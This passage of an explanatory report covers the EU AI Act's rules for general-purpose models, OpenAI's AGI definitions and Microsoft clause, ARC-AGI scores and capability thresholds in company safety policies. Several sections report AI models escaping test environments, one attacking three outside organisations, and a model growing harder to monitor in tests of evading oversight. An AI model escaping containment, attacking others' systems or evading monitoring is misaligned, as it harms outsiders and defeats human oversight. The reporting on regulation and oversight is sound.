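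The line also has a weakness, which some of the same researchers pointed out. In *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues observe that any task precise enough to serve as a benchmark is also precise enough for developers to optimise for. If developers keep turning judgement into something a computer can score, the open-ended category will shrink, and "open-ended" could come to mean whatever nobody has yet found a way to check, much as Larry Tesler said intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. Having the original researchers as judges guards against this, as long as the critics accept the verdict when a machine passes.

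The distinction matters especially for forecasts of sudden, explosive progress, many of which assume that AI will take over AI research. A machine that cannot recognise a failed idea would delay that. Kapoor and colleagues still expect highly capable models to be widely available, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defence. Other dangers involve the tasks at which machines are improving fastest, such as breaking into computers, where the attacker finds out at once whether an attempt has worked.

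## The EU AI Act and general-purpose models

While researchers argued about whether language models understand anything, European Union legislators were drafting the AI Act, which would regulate AI mostly by how people use it. A language model has no particular use until somebody gives it one, so it did not clearly fit into the first draft.

### A law organised by purpose

The European Commission proposes EU laws. The Council, which represents national governments, and the elected Parliament then amend them and negotiate a final text. The Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021 sorted "uses of AI" by whether their risk was unacceptable, high, or low to minimal. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and imposed most of its requirements on a list of high-risk ones. A system's category depended largely on its intended purpose, the use its provider had in mind.

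Classifying AI systems by their intended use works well for narrow systems. A program that looks for skin cancer and one that looks for potholes may use similar technology, but a missed tumour matters more than a missed pothole. The approach works badly for a model like GPT-3, which OpenAI was already selling access to in 2021. If a small company had used GPT-3 to build a tool for sorting job applications, one of the listed high-risk uses, the company would have had to meet the Act's requirements on data quality and documentation, although only OpenAI knew how it had trained the model. OpenAI would probably have had few duties, because it had not named a high-risk purpose.

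Some dangers could not appear on a list of intended uses, because nobody sells a model for helping strangers break into a bank or for escaping from a test environment.

### The exemption of November 2021

Slovenia, which then held the Council's rotating presidency, tried to settle the matter with an exemption. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), a draft dated 29 November, added Article 52a, under which selling or using a general-purpose AI system would not in itself bring the system under the Act. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) reproduces the explanation that such systems "should not be considered as having an intended purpose". Anyone who later gave the system a regulated purpose would legally become its provider and take on a provider's duties.

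The reasoning had some merit. The presidency pointed out in its progress report to the Council of the EU that the maker of a general-purpose system might have little or no influence over whether another company's product complied. But that company had just as little influence over how the maker had trained the model.

In 2016, the White House committee had set aside AI's long-term dangers because existing systems were too narrow, but Article 52a would have made generality a reason to exempt some systems.

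The same draft narrowed the definition of AI to systems that work out how to reach a goal by "learning, reasoning or modelling". The presidency wanted to exclude traditional software that people don't normally regard as AI. The narrower definition wrote something like the AI effect into law, although for a practical reason, since a very broad definition might have covered ordinary spreadsheets. It also meant the Act would cover a learning system that wrongly denied people welfare payments but might not cover a simple formula that made the same mistakes.

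### Who wanted which definition

The exemption in Article 52a did not last. On 13 May 2022, France, which had taken over the presidency, proposed deleting the article. According to Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022), the new text imposed some duties on general-purpose systems "which may be used as high risk AI systems".

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, lobbied for a broad definition that month. Its paper *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) proposed covering any system that performs generally applicable functions and can have "multiple intended and unintended purposes". The word "unintended" was important because models were acquiring abilities their makers had not planned. GPT-3, for example, had learned to write simple computer programs. The institute also argued that one flaw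 in a general-purpose model could affect hundreds of products built on it, and that software spreads to new uses much faster than the EU can pass laws.

Business groups wanted the Act to keep regulating uses of AI. BusinessEurope, a federation of employers' organisations, objected that broad regulation of general-purpose AI "defies the logic of the risk-based approach". In a September 2022 paper for EU officials, which *Time* magazine published the following June, OpenAI similarly argued that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system by itself, though people might put it to high-risk uses. OpenAI's Sam Altman then signed the May 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The two positions are compatible, because GPT-3 was a weak model and the statement was mostly about future ones. But the company described its technology to regulators as a neutral component and to the public as a possible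 danger to humanity.

In Gieryn's terms, BusinessEurope and OpenAI were defending autonomy. BusinessEurope was right that a rule for general-purpose models did not fit a law based on purposes, but that was a fault in the law's design and had no bearing on whether the models were safe. Both sides also said they were protecting innovation. The institute cited a warning from ALLAI, an organisation that promotes responsible AI, that the exemption would leave small European companies to bear all the compliance costs while the large American and Chinese developers of the models bore none.

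### Before and after ChatGPT

EU governments' representatives unanimously approved a text covering general-purpose systems twelve days before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, according to the Council of the EU's account of its negotiations. Ministers adopted the text on 6 December. These dates only partly support the common claim that ChatGPT forced general-purpose AI into the Act.

Under that text, some of the requirements for high-risk systems would apply to general-purpose ones, but only after secondary legislation had specified how, following a consultation and an impact assessment. General-purpose AI was now within the law's scope, but its makers' obligations were still undefined.

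ChatGPT probably had more influence on the next step. Millions of people were using it when Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023. A later note by the Council of the EU contrasts the two approaches. Parliament had written a separate Article 28b, which placed duties directly on the makers of "foundation models", its name for models trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks. These duties included identifying and reducing foreseeable risks.

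Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise* reported shortly before the final negotiations that France, Germany and Italy did not support the approach to foundation models proposed by Spain, which now held the presidency. The three governments wanted codes of conduct for the makers of these models, and argued that the Act should regulate applications rather than the technology. France had helped to remove the exemption in 2022, but it held the presidency then and was supposed to look for compromise, so it may not have been expressing its own view. By late 2023 France had a promising model maker, Mistral, and Germany had Aleph Alpha, so both had a commercial reason to prefer lighter rules.

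### How the final Act classes a model

Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023. The *GPAI Compromise proposal* (2023), a draft from 6 December, already had nearly the final definition, which describes a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other products. Because the definition depends on what a model can do, a maker can no longer avoid the rules by declining to name a purpose.

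Makers of all general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of their training data. The most capable models form an additional class, general-purpose models with "systemic risk", whose makers must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. Under the EU AI Act's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51–56)*, a model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes high-impact capabilities if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as an addition or a multiplication). Training at that scale cost tens of millions of euros in 2024, according to the Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

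For most language models, engineers can estimate the number of operations with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens

For each token, or word fragment, the computer performs about two operations per weight to make its prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. The formula gives very different results for GPT-3 and for the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1:

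| Model | Weights | Training tokens | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Llama 3.1 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose, as a rule of thumb, if training it took more than 10²³ operations and it can produce language or turn text into images or video. GPT-3 and Llama 3.1 both qualify. GPT-3 took about one-thirtieth of the computation set as the threshold for systemic risk. Llama 3.1 took almost four times the threshold, so the law presumes that it poses systemic risk, although Meta could present evidence that it doesn't. A chess program that took as much computation as Llama 3.1 would not count as a general-purpose model, because it produces only moves.

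### Why the Act does not need a definition of AGI

None of these steps requires deciding whether a model is AGI, understands what it writes or matches a human. The Act, as published in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Officials therefore compare models with one another rather than with people. The Act's term "general-purpose AI model" also names the systems that fell between the White House committee's two categories.

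Comparing models with one another can understate danger, because a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon would remain just as dangerous after better models appeared. The fixed threshold for the number of operations partly corrects this, since an older model stays above it unless the Commission raises it.

A compute figure has practical advantages. Developers know roughly how much computation they will use before training starts, and they can't lower the figure by doing badly on a test. But it is only a proxy for ability, as chess once was, and it misses several things:

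- Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Article 51 mentions such improvements as a reason to revise the threshold.
- The figure covers training, but reasoning models also gain ability from the computation they use while answering.
- A model that can browse the web and run programs may do far more damage than the same model confined to a chat window, although both took the same computation to train.
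- A narrow program that only finds weaknesses in bank security falls outside the rules for general-purpose models, however much computation went into it.

The European Commission can make up for some of these gaps by adding models to the class. Under its guidance, a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive. Some companies instead use their own safety policies to name the dangerous abilities they are looking for.

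### The agents that left their test environments

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control and cyberattacks among the systemic risks that makers must address, and the first test of the AI Office's new powers involved both.

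That summer, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. On 26 August, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the Commission had asked more than 30 companies about their safety and security measures and how they trained their models.

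The inquiry narrowed in October. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. One topic was whether companies run models in environments the models can't break out of. On 9 October, the Act's scientific panel of 60 independent experts held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents.

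Bloomberg, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a spokesperson who confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. A company that breaks the rules could be fined up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales.

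Whether the Act applies to these incidents depends on another definition. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, quotes Article 2(8), which exempts "any research, testing or development activity" before a model or system goes on the market or into service. The definition of a general-purpose model similarly excludes models used in research before their release. Some lawyers conclude that the Commission cannot act, because both incidents happened during tests.

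Several arguments could be made against relying on the exemption for work before release. The people who spoke to Bloomberg said the incidents might count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model's lifecycle as beginning with its main training run, which would support duties before release. Apollo Research argues that the Act may apply once a company starts using a system internally. If a model was already on the market when the company tested it, the exemption would be harder to invoke.

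*EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* notes that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. This is another possible reply, but it is weaker than it looks because the Act uses the phrase for planned trials with human participants and official approval. Nobody planned these attacks, even though they happened in the real world, on another organisation's computers.

Legislators drafted the research exemption to protect scientific freedom, and it first appeared in the same November 2021 compromise as Article 52a. It is also useful because regulators want companies to look for dangerous behaviour before release, and heavy duties on every experiment might discourage them. The exemption makes sense if research can harm outsiders only after somebody turns the results into a product, but an agent that escapes from a test can harm them before then.

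### Measuring the delay

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* had described the harms of large language models in March 2021, a month before the Commission's proposal. If the French draft of May 2022 marks the point at which lawmakers began to treat such models as a reason to act, recognition took about 14 months. The Act's timetable shows how much of the later wait was simply the pace of legislation:

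| Date | Step | Full months after the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 29 November 2021 | Council draft exempts general-purpose systems | 7 |
| 13 May 2022 | French draft removes the exemption | 12 |
| 6 December 2022 | Council adopts its position | 19 |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament adopts its position | 25 |
| 12 July 2024 | Final Act published | 38 |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of general-purpose rules begins | 63 |
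| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses due to apply | 79 |

Article 52a explicitly gave a definition as the reason for an exemption. Most earlier cases lack such a statement. But the article lasted only five and a half months, in a draft with no legal force. Removing it did not bring the rules into effect any sooner, because the rest of the Act was still years from completion.

The first draft of the law already covered high-risk uses, but legislators have since postponed those rules, which will now apply 16 months after the AI Office began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models. Leaving general-purpose models out of that draft therefore did not put their regulation behind that of high-risk uses. At most, the dispute over these models prolonged the final negotiations, which lasted about six months after Parliament's vote, but negotiators were also arguing about police use of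 face recognition.

The research exemption could cause a longer delay than Article 52a did, because it is already law. If the lawyers' reading prevails, the Commission cannot penalise a company for an escape during testing until legislators amend the Act.

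## OpenAI's AGI in its charter, its contract and its 2026 announcement

EU legislators wrote rules for general-purpose models without having to define AGI. OpenAI made the term central to its founding principles and made its most important business agreement depend on it. When the company released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, its president welcomed reporters to the "AGI era". After computers mastered chess and Go, many people redrew the boundary of intelligence to keep machines outside it. Musser observes that the leading AI companies are now trying to remove that boundary.

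### The charter of 2018

OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A machine could meet this definition without being conscious or understanding anything, so John Searle's Chinese room argument doesn't apply to it. The definition is also stricter than the usual idea of roughly human ability, because the machine has to do better than people. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) summed up the plan as making machines smarter than people.

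The word "most" is ambiguous because it could refer to jobs or wages. Suppose desk jobs make up 45 per cent of a country's jobs but account for 60 per cent of its wages. A program that outperformed everyone at desk work and could do nothing else would be AGI if "most" refers to wages, but not if it refers to jobs. Raising one's own children is unpaid, so it might not count at all.

OpenAI also feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions. It promised in its charter that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. This was sensible because the promise would take effect before AGI existed. But OpenAI would judge for itself how close the rival was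 and whether its values were good enough, and it left the details to be settled case by case.

### The Microsoft agreement

In July 2019 Microsoft invested in OpenAI, which said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to pay for computing power. Under the agreement, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause through statements on OpenAI's website. The clause fitted OpenAI's charter, because selling AGI to one investor in advance would have conflicted with the aim of benefiting all of humanity. But it also gave OpenAI a financial reason to announce AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute the announcement. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI alone could decide when it had achieved AGI.

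The two companies had already privately agreed on a more measurable test. In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported on documents OpenAI had given investors. Under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would count as having achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this as an addition to the older test of outperforming people at most commercially valuable work. OpenAI was then losing money and expected no annual profit until 2029.

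A profit test suits a contract because accountants can check it, which nobody can do for "most economically valuable work", but it is a poor measure of ability. If three companies built machines that could do every job, competition might push prices down until none of them made much profit, and by this test none of them would have AGI. A company that used a narrow program to dominate advertising might come closer to passing. The test also doesn't measure danger, so knowing when investors' returns have reached a ceiling wouldn't help a safety official work out what a machine could do if it went wrong.

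On 28 October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft signed a new agreement. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI it made. Microsoft would receive a share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel verified AGI, and would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would run through 2032 whether or not AGI arrived.

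In a joint statement on 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for recognising it had not changed. They removed the AGI trigger two months later, on 27 April, when OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. Willison took this to mean that the clause was no longer in force, and The Decoder reported the same.

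| Date | Step | What depended on AGI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | OpenAI publishes its charter | A promise to help a safety-conscious rival that gets close first |
| July 2019 | Microsoft invests | Microsoft's commercial rights |
| 2023 | The companies adopt a test of about $100 billion in profits | Microsoft's commercial rights |
| October 2025 | The companies add an expert panel | Revenue share, exclusive rights and access to research methods |
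| April 2026 | The companies amend the agreement | No payment or licence |

OpenAI had defined AGI to the public in terms of work and to investors in terms of profit. Gieryn found that John Tyndall likewise described science differently to different audiences. OpenAI had a better reason than most for doing this, because a contract needs a test that a court could apply. Still, while the clause was in force, it made the term "AGI" less useful as a warning. If OpenAI had announced that it had built AGI and that the world should be careful, Microsoft would have had good reason to treat the announcement as a bid for better terms.

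### Brockman and Huang

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, a little over four months after it removed the trigger. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, the company's president, personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified. He had once expected AGI to arrive in one big moment, but *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he now thought it had come in pieces and that calling Astra the first AGI was "reasonable".

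When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract. He called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to The New Stack, which Siegler quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. He was vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. There, he said the model that would cross most people's threshold might be the previous one, Astra or the next one, a claim that no test of Astra could prove wrong.

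Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, was less cautious. On 6 September he wrote on X that "AGI has arrived", but gave no definition. He had accepted one in March. Fortune (2026) reports that the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him about an AI that could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion, and that Huang said AGI had already been achieved.

Huang, who wanted to sell another 400,000 chips, had a financial interest in saying that AGI had arrived. According to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February, and OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's chips. Huang was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built the data centre, who had called its site in Abilene, Texas, "the birthplace of AGI". On the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist,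 Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for extreme caution, arguing that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer. Pachocki wanted to slow down, but he and Huang both thought Astra was very capable.

Gary Marcus replied to Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes him as saying that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions" and was trying to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat". Four days later the AGI Society, which grew out of the small group that had popularised the term AGI, made a similar complaint about both executives. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither had named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and that no empirical test of AGI was generally accepted.

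The society also warned against adding together the achievements of different machines. Within days of the launch, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that an internal model more capable than Astra had produced the proof, and that the company then used Astra to put it into a form a computer could check. The society noted that the proof was still subject to independent scrutiny. It counted the work as evidence of what OpenAI could build, but Huang's claim was about Astra.

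### How the ARC-AGI tests work

The most striking evidence for Astra came from the ARC-AGI-3 test. François Chollet, who defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills, published the first version of ARC-AGI in 2019. A non-profit, ARC Prize, now runs the series.

Each puzzle in the first version shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and then apply it to a new grid. In one of the published puzzles, green shapes lie on a black background, and the rule is to colour yellow any black squares that the green ones completely enclose. Here is a small grid that follows the same rule, with # for green, o for yellow and dots for black:

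```
Before               After
. # # # . # # .      . # # # . # # .
. # . # . # . .      . # o # . # . .
. # # # . # # .      . # # # . # # .
```

The middle square of the left shape turns yellow because the shape is closed, while that of the right shape stays black because the shape has a gap. The solver has to work out that enclosure matters, and knowledge gained from reading vast amounts of internet text is little help. People find such puzzles easy. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97 and 98 per cent on the first version's private puzzles, and that between them they solved every one.

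Language models did badly on ARC-AGI-1 for years. In December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored as much as 87.5 per cent with a great deal of computation, so high that the test could do little to distinguish better models. ARC Prize announced ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It had the same format but harder rules, and at least two members of the public had solved each puzzle without training. The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24 per cent, according to ARC Prize. Company models with larger budgets soon did much better, and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6 per cent in February 2026.

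ARC-AGI-3, which followed in March 2026, replaced the grids with small games that come without instructions. Players must work out what the controls do, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who finished, so a player who makes many wrong moves before succeeding scores worse than one who quickly understands the game.

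### Two scores for one model

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra two scores, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent. The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. Under ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, the model keeps only the notes it has written down between one move and the next. OpenAI's adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and compresses long sessions to fit in the model's memory.

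| Setting | Standard harness | OpenAI's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum reasoning | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High reasoning | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| No extra reasoning | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did much better with the adapter and no extra reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. Keeping track of what it had already worked out mattered more than thinking longer about each move. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises many reports, including its own, for comparing Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model. Sol had used the standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7 per cent on that harness, which is still a very large improvement.

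Both scores are useful. A scientist comparing models needs the standard harness. The adapter score is more informative for somebody who wants to know what Astra can do in the world, because any developer can use the same features. People also rely on working memory, and tests of human intelligence don't erase it after every move.

With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than machines even after machines learned to finish the games, and it said that this had not happened. It still declined to call Astra AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, "as efficiently as a human can", and the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world.

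"Efficiently" can also mean several things. Astra learned from fewer actions than people did, but the run that scored 99.9 per cent cost $18,817. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted and $5 more for each one they completed. For the price of that run, ARC Prize could have paid people to complete more than a thousand games, far more than the test contains. The human brain has an even greater advantage in energy use. But prices fall quickly, and a machine that is expensive to run may still be dangerous.

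### Whether replacing a solved test is evasion

Models have largely solved three of ARC Prize's tests in less than two years, and each time ARC Prize has denied that the successful model was AGI. To outsiders, it looks as if ARC Prize raises the standard whenever a model meets it. *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that a fourth test will focus on invention.

In August 2025, ARC Prize reported what it had learned from a month-long preview of ARC-AGI-3. At the end of that year, the best competition entry had still solved only about a quarter of ARC-AGI-2, so ARC Prize had not invented the new test to explain away a machine's success on the old one. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It also accepted the result, calling Astra a "step-function change" in what the best models can do.

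Chollet has also said that the series will end when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. In December 2024 he wrote that AGI will have arrived at that point. This is a commitment, but an open-ended one, because somebody can always keep looking for such tasks.

A test of invention might break that commitment. ARC Prize says it is exploring how to measure "open-ended innovation" and whether a system can improve itself. Bauschard describes a thought experiment from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, in which a machine trained only on what people knew in 1910 has to come up with general relativity. Hardly anyone could pass such a test, so failing it would not put a machine below ordinary human ability. The test would still be worth having, especially for judging risk. But if ARC Prize used such tests to measure the distance to AGI, it would have changed its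 definition from a human standard to a superhuman one.

### One model, several verdicts

*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 Google DeepMind framework by Meredith Morris and colleagues, rated ChatGPT as "emerging AGI", the lowest rating for a general system. It means that the system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. By this scale, a weak kind of AGI had existed for almost three years when Astra came out, and the remaining question was what level it had reached.

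Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and 32 co-authors took a different approach in *A Definition of AGI*, published in October 2025. They defined AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and borrowed a list of mental abilities from the psychology of human intelligence. It covers ten areas, including knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, vision, hearing, speed and two kinds of long-term memory. Each is worth 10 per cent:

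AGI score = a₁ + a₂ + … + a₁₀

Each a is the score in one area, from 0 to 10 per cent. GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT in 2023, scored 27 per cent. GPT-5 scored 57 per cent, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

The two schemes can classify a model differently even when its abilities aren't in dispute. Suppose a model earns full marks in nine areas and none for storing memories. Hendrycks and colleagues would score it at 90 per cent, which falls short of AGI, and they compare such a system to a person with amnesia. *Levels of AGI* could rank the same model as competent or better, because it requires a model to do well only at most tasks. The lower rating is more informative here because it shows an employer that the model may forget by the next day what it has learned, which an average over many tasks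 might hide.

Astra raises the same problem, because what it learned during the ARC games disappeared at the end of each run, according to the consultancy Forrester. Hendrycks and colleagues treat long contexts and searchable notes as workarounds for missing memory, so by their standard Astra would probably lose most of the marks for memory storage. Brockman told Stratechery that as long as a system adapts to the person using it, whether it remembers through its weights or a scratchpad is a detail. Each position makes sense for a different purpose, since an employer may not care where the memory is kept but a psychologist comparing a machine's mind with a human one does.

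Marcus was one of Hendrycks's co-authors, but he used a different standard when he answered Huang. At the end of 2024, he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, had bet on whether AI could do ten tasks, and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, lists three of them: writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, laughing at the right moments in a film, and mastering a new video game within hours. In a comment at Astra's launch, reproduced in the Physics Forums thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus said that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten.

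Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts toward superintelligence, which is partly right. Marcus did not invent the ten tasks to deny Astra the title, since he had set them almost two years before Astra and about ten months before the Hendrycks definition appeared. But he chose the harder of the two standards he had supported, and very few well-educated adults could write an Oscar-calibre screenplay. His tasks were also starting to look less securely beyond AI's reach. Another of them is to convert mathematicians' written proofs into a form that a computer can check, and OpenAI said Astra had just done something similar with the proposed Navier–Stokes proof.

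In an earlier paper, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus objects that claims of AGI depend on redefining what the term has historically meant. But the term has no single historical meaning, since Gubrud's 1997 definition was about replacing people and Wang and Goertzel's 2007 definition was about potential.

Forrester applied a definition it had published in August 2025, which has four stages, and concluded that Astra had just reached the first. Anyone who wants a different answer can find a standard that gives it:

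| Standard | What it requires | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforming people at most valuable work | Not shown |
| *Levels of AGI* | Performance on most cognitive tasks | At least "emerging AGI" |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | All the abilities of a well-educated adult | Probably not, because of memory |
| ARC Prize | Learning any human skill as efficiently as people do | Not yet shown |
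| Marcus and Brundage | Eight of ten difficult tasks | No |
| Forrester | Learning, collaborating and building tools, under supervision | Yes, barely |
| Huang's test in March | Building a billion-dollar company | Not shown |

The case that Astra meets OpenAI's own definition of AGI is weaker than the launch suggested. The AGI Society lists OpenAI's reported scores, including 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer software. That score is impressive, but it doesn't show that Astra outperforms people at most paid work, as the definition requires. Astra also wasn't clearly ahead of its rivals. The Next Web reports that it scored five points below Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on a broad index compiled by the company Artificial Analysis. If Astra was AGI because of its breadth, Fable 5.1 had at least as good a claim.

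Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who became chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, has compared AGI to a region with vague boundaries that people are approaching. The comparison explains most of this disagreement, because people can agree about what an AI system can do but disagree about whether it counts as AGI. They need to settle that question only if something depends on the answer, such as a payment or a change in the law. Otherwise, they would do better to study what AI systems will be able to do next.

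### What the announcement changed

If Brockman had made his claim a year earlier, he could have set off a dispute over large sums. Under the October 2025 terms, a declaration of AGI by OpenAI would have gone to the expert panel, and Microsoft's revenue share would have ended if the panel confirmed it. By September 2026, no payment to Microsoft depended on such a declaration. This may be why Brockman felt free to use "AGI" so loosely, though he did not say so.

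Investors hardly reacted to the claim that AGI had arrived. On the first day of trading after Huang's post, Nvidia's shares fell 2 per cent, while those of CoreWeave, a data centre company that depends heavily on OpenAI, rose 15 per cent. Gil Luria, an analyst quoted by Roytburg, said OpenAI's partners gained because Astra had put OpenAI back in the lead. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that interest rates are a better guide than share prices. By his rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of economic growth adds about a point to real interest rates, so if investors expected growth of 10 per cent a year, real rates would be close to 10 per cent too. They were far below that, and Astra had barely moved them. This shows that investors did not expect explosive growth, but it is weak evidence about the model itself, which could be very capable or very dangerous and still take years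 to change the economy.

The announcement had even less effect on safety duties. The charter's promise to assist another project applies only if that project gets close to AGI before OpenAI does. If Astra is AGI, OpenAI got there first and the promise doesn't apply. If it isn't, and Brockman is right that the next model may be, then a careful rival of similar strength could be close enough to trigger the promise. OpenAI therefore has an interest in whether Astra counts as AGI. In *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a statement published the day before the contract changed, OpenAI's chief executive did not repeat the promise. He wrote more generally that the company would sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further.

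Public oversight of Astra did not depend on whether it was called AGI either. OpenAI gave the model to the US government for review before release, but The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) points out that this was voluntary, and that the European Commission can evaluate a model only once it is on the market.

None of this suggests that a definition of AGI delayed a safeguard for Astra. OpenAI's leaders were openly worried for reasons that had little to do with the term. Two months before the launch, the company disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face during testing. It also acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and called the decline serious. Altman predicted in Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026) that progress on alignment and safety would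 set the company's pace from then on.

OpenAI at first released Astra only to selected organisations, and it trained the version for ordinary customers to refuse advanced cybersecurity tasks. The company had found that the model could discover unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems and exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. Under OpenAI's safety policy, that one ability was enough to require stronger safeguards.

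## Capability thresholds in company safety policies

The OpenAI policy that required stronger safeguards for Astra uses capability thresholds. Each threshold names a dangerous ability that should trigger extra safeguards once a model has it. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had their own by May 2024. The EU's threshold is instead based on the amount of computation used to train a model.

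### Three policies

The current text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and it was still in force when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December. It has four thresholds:

- helping people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage;
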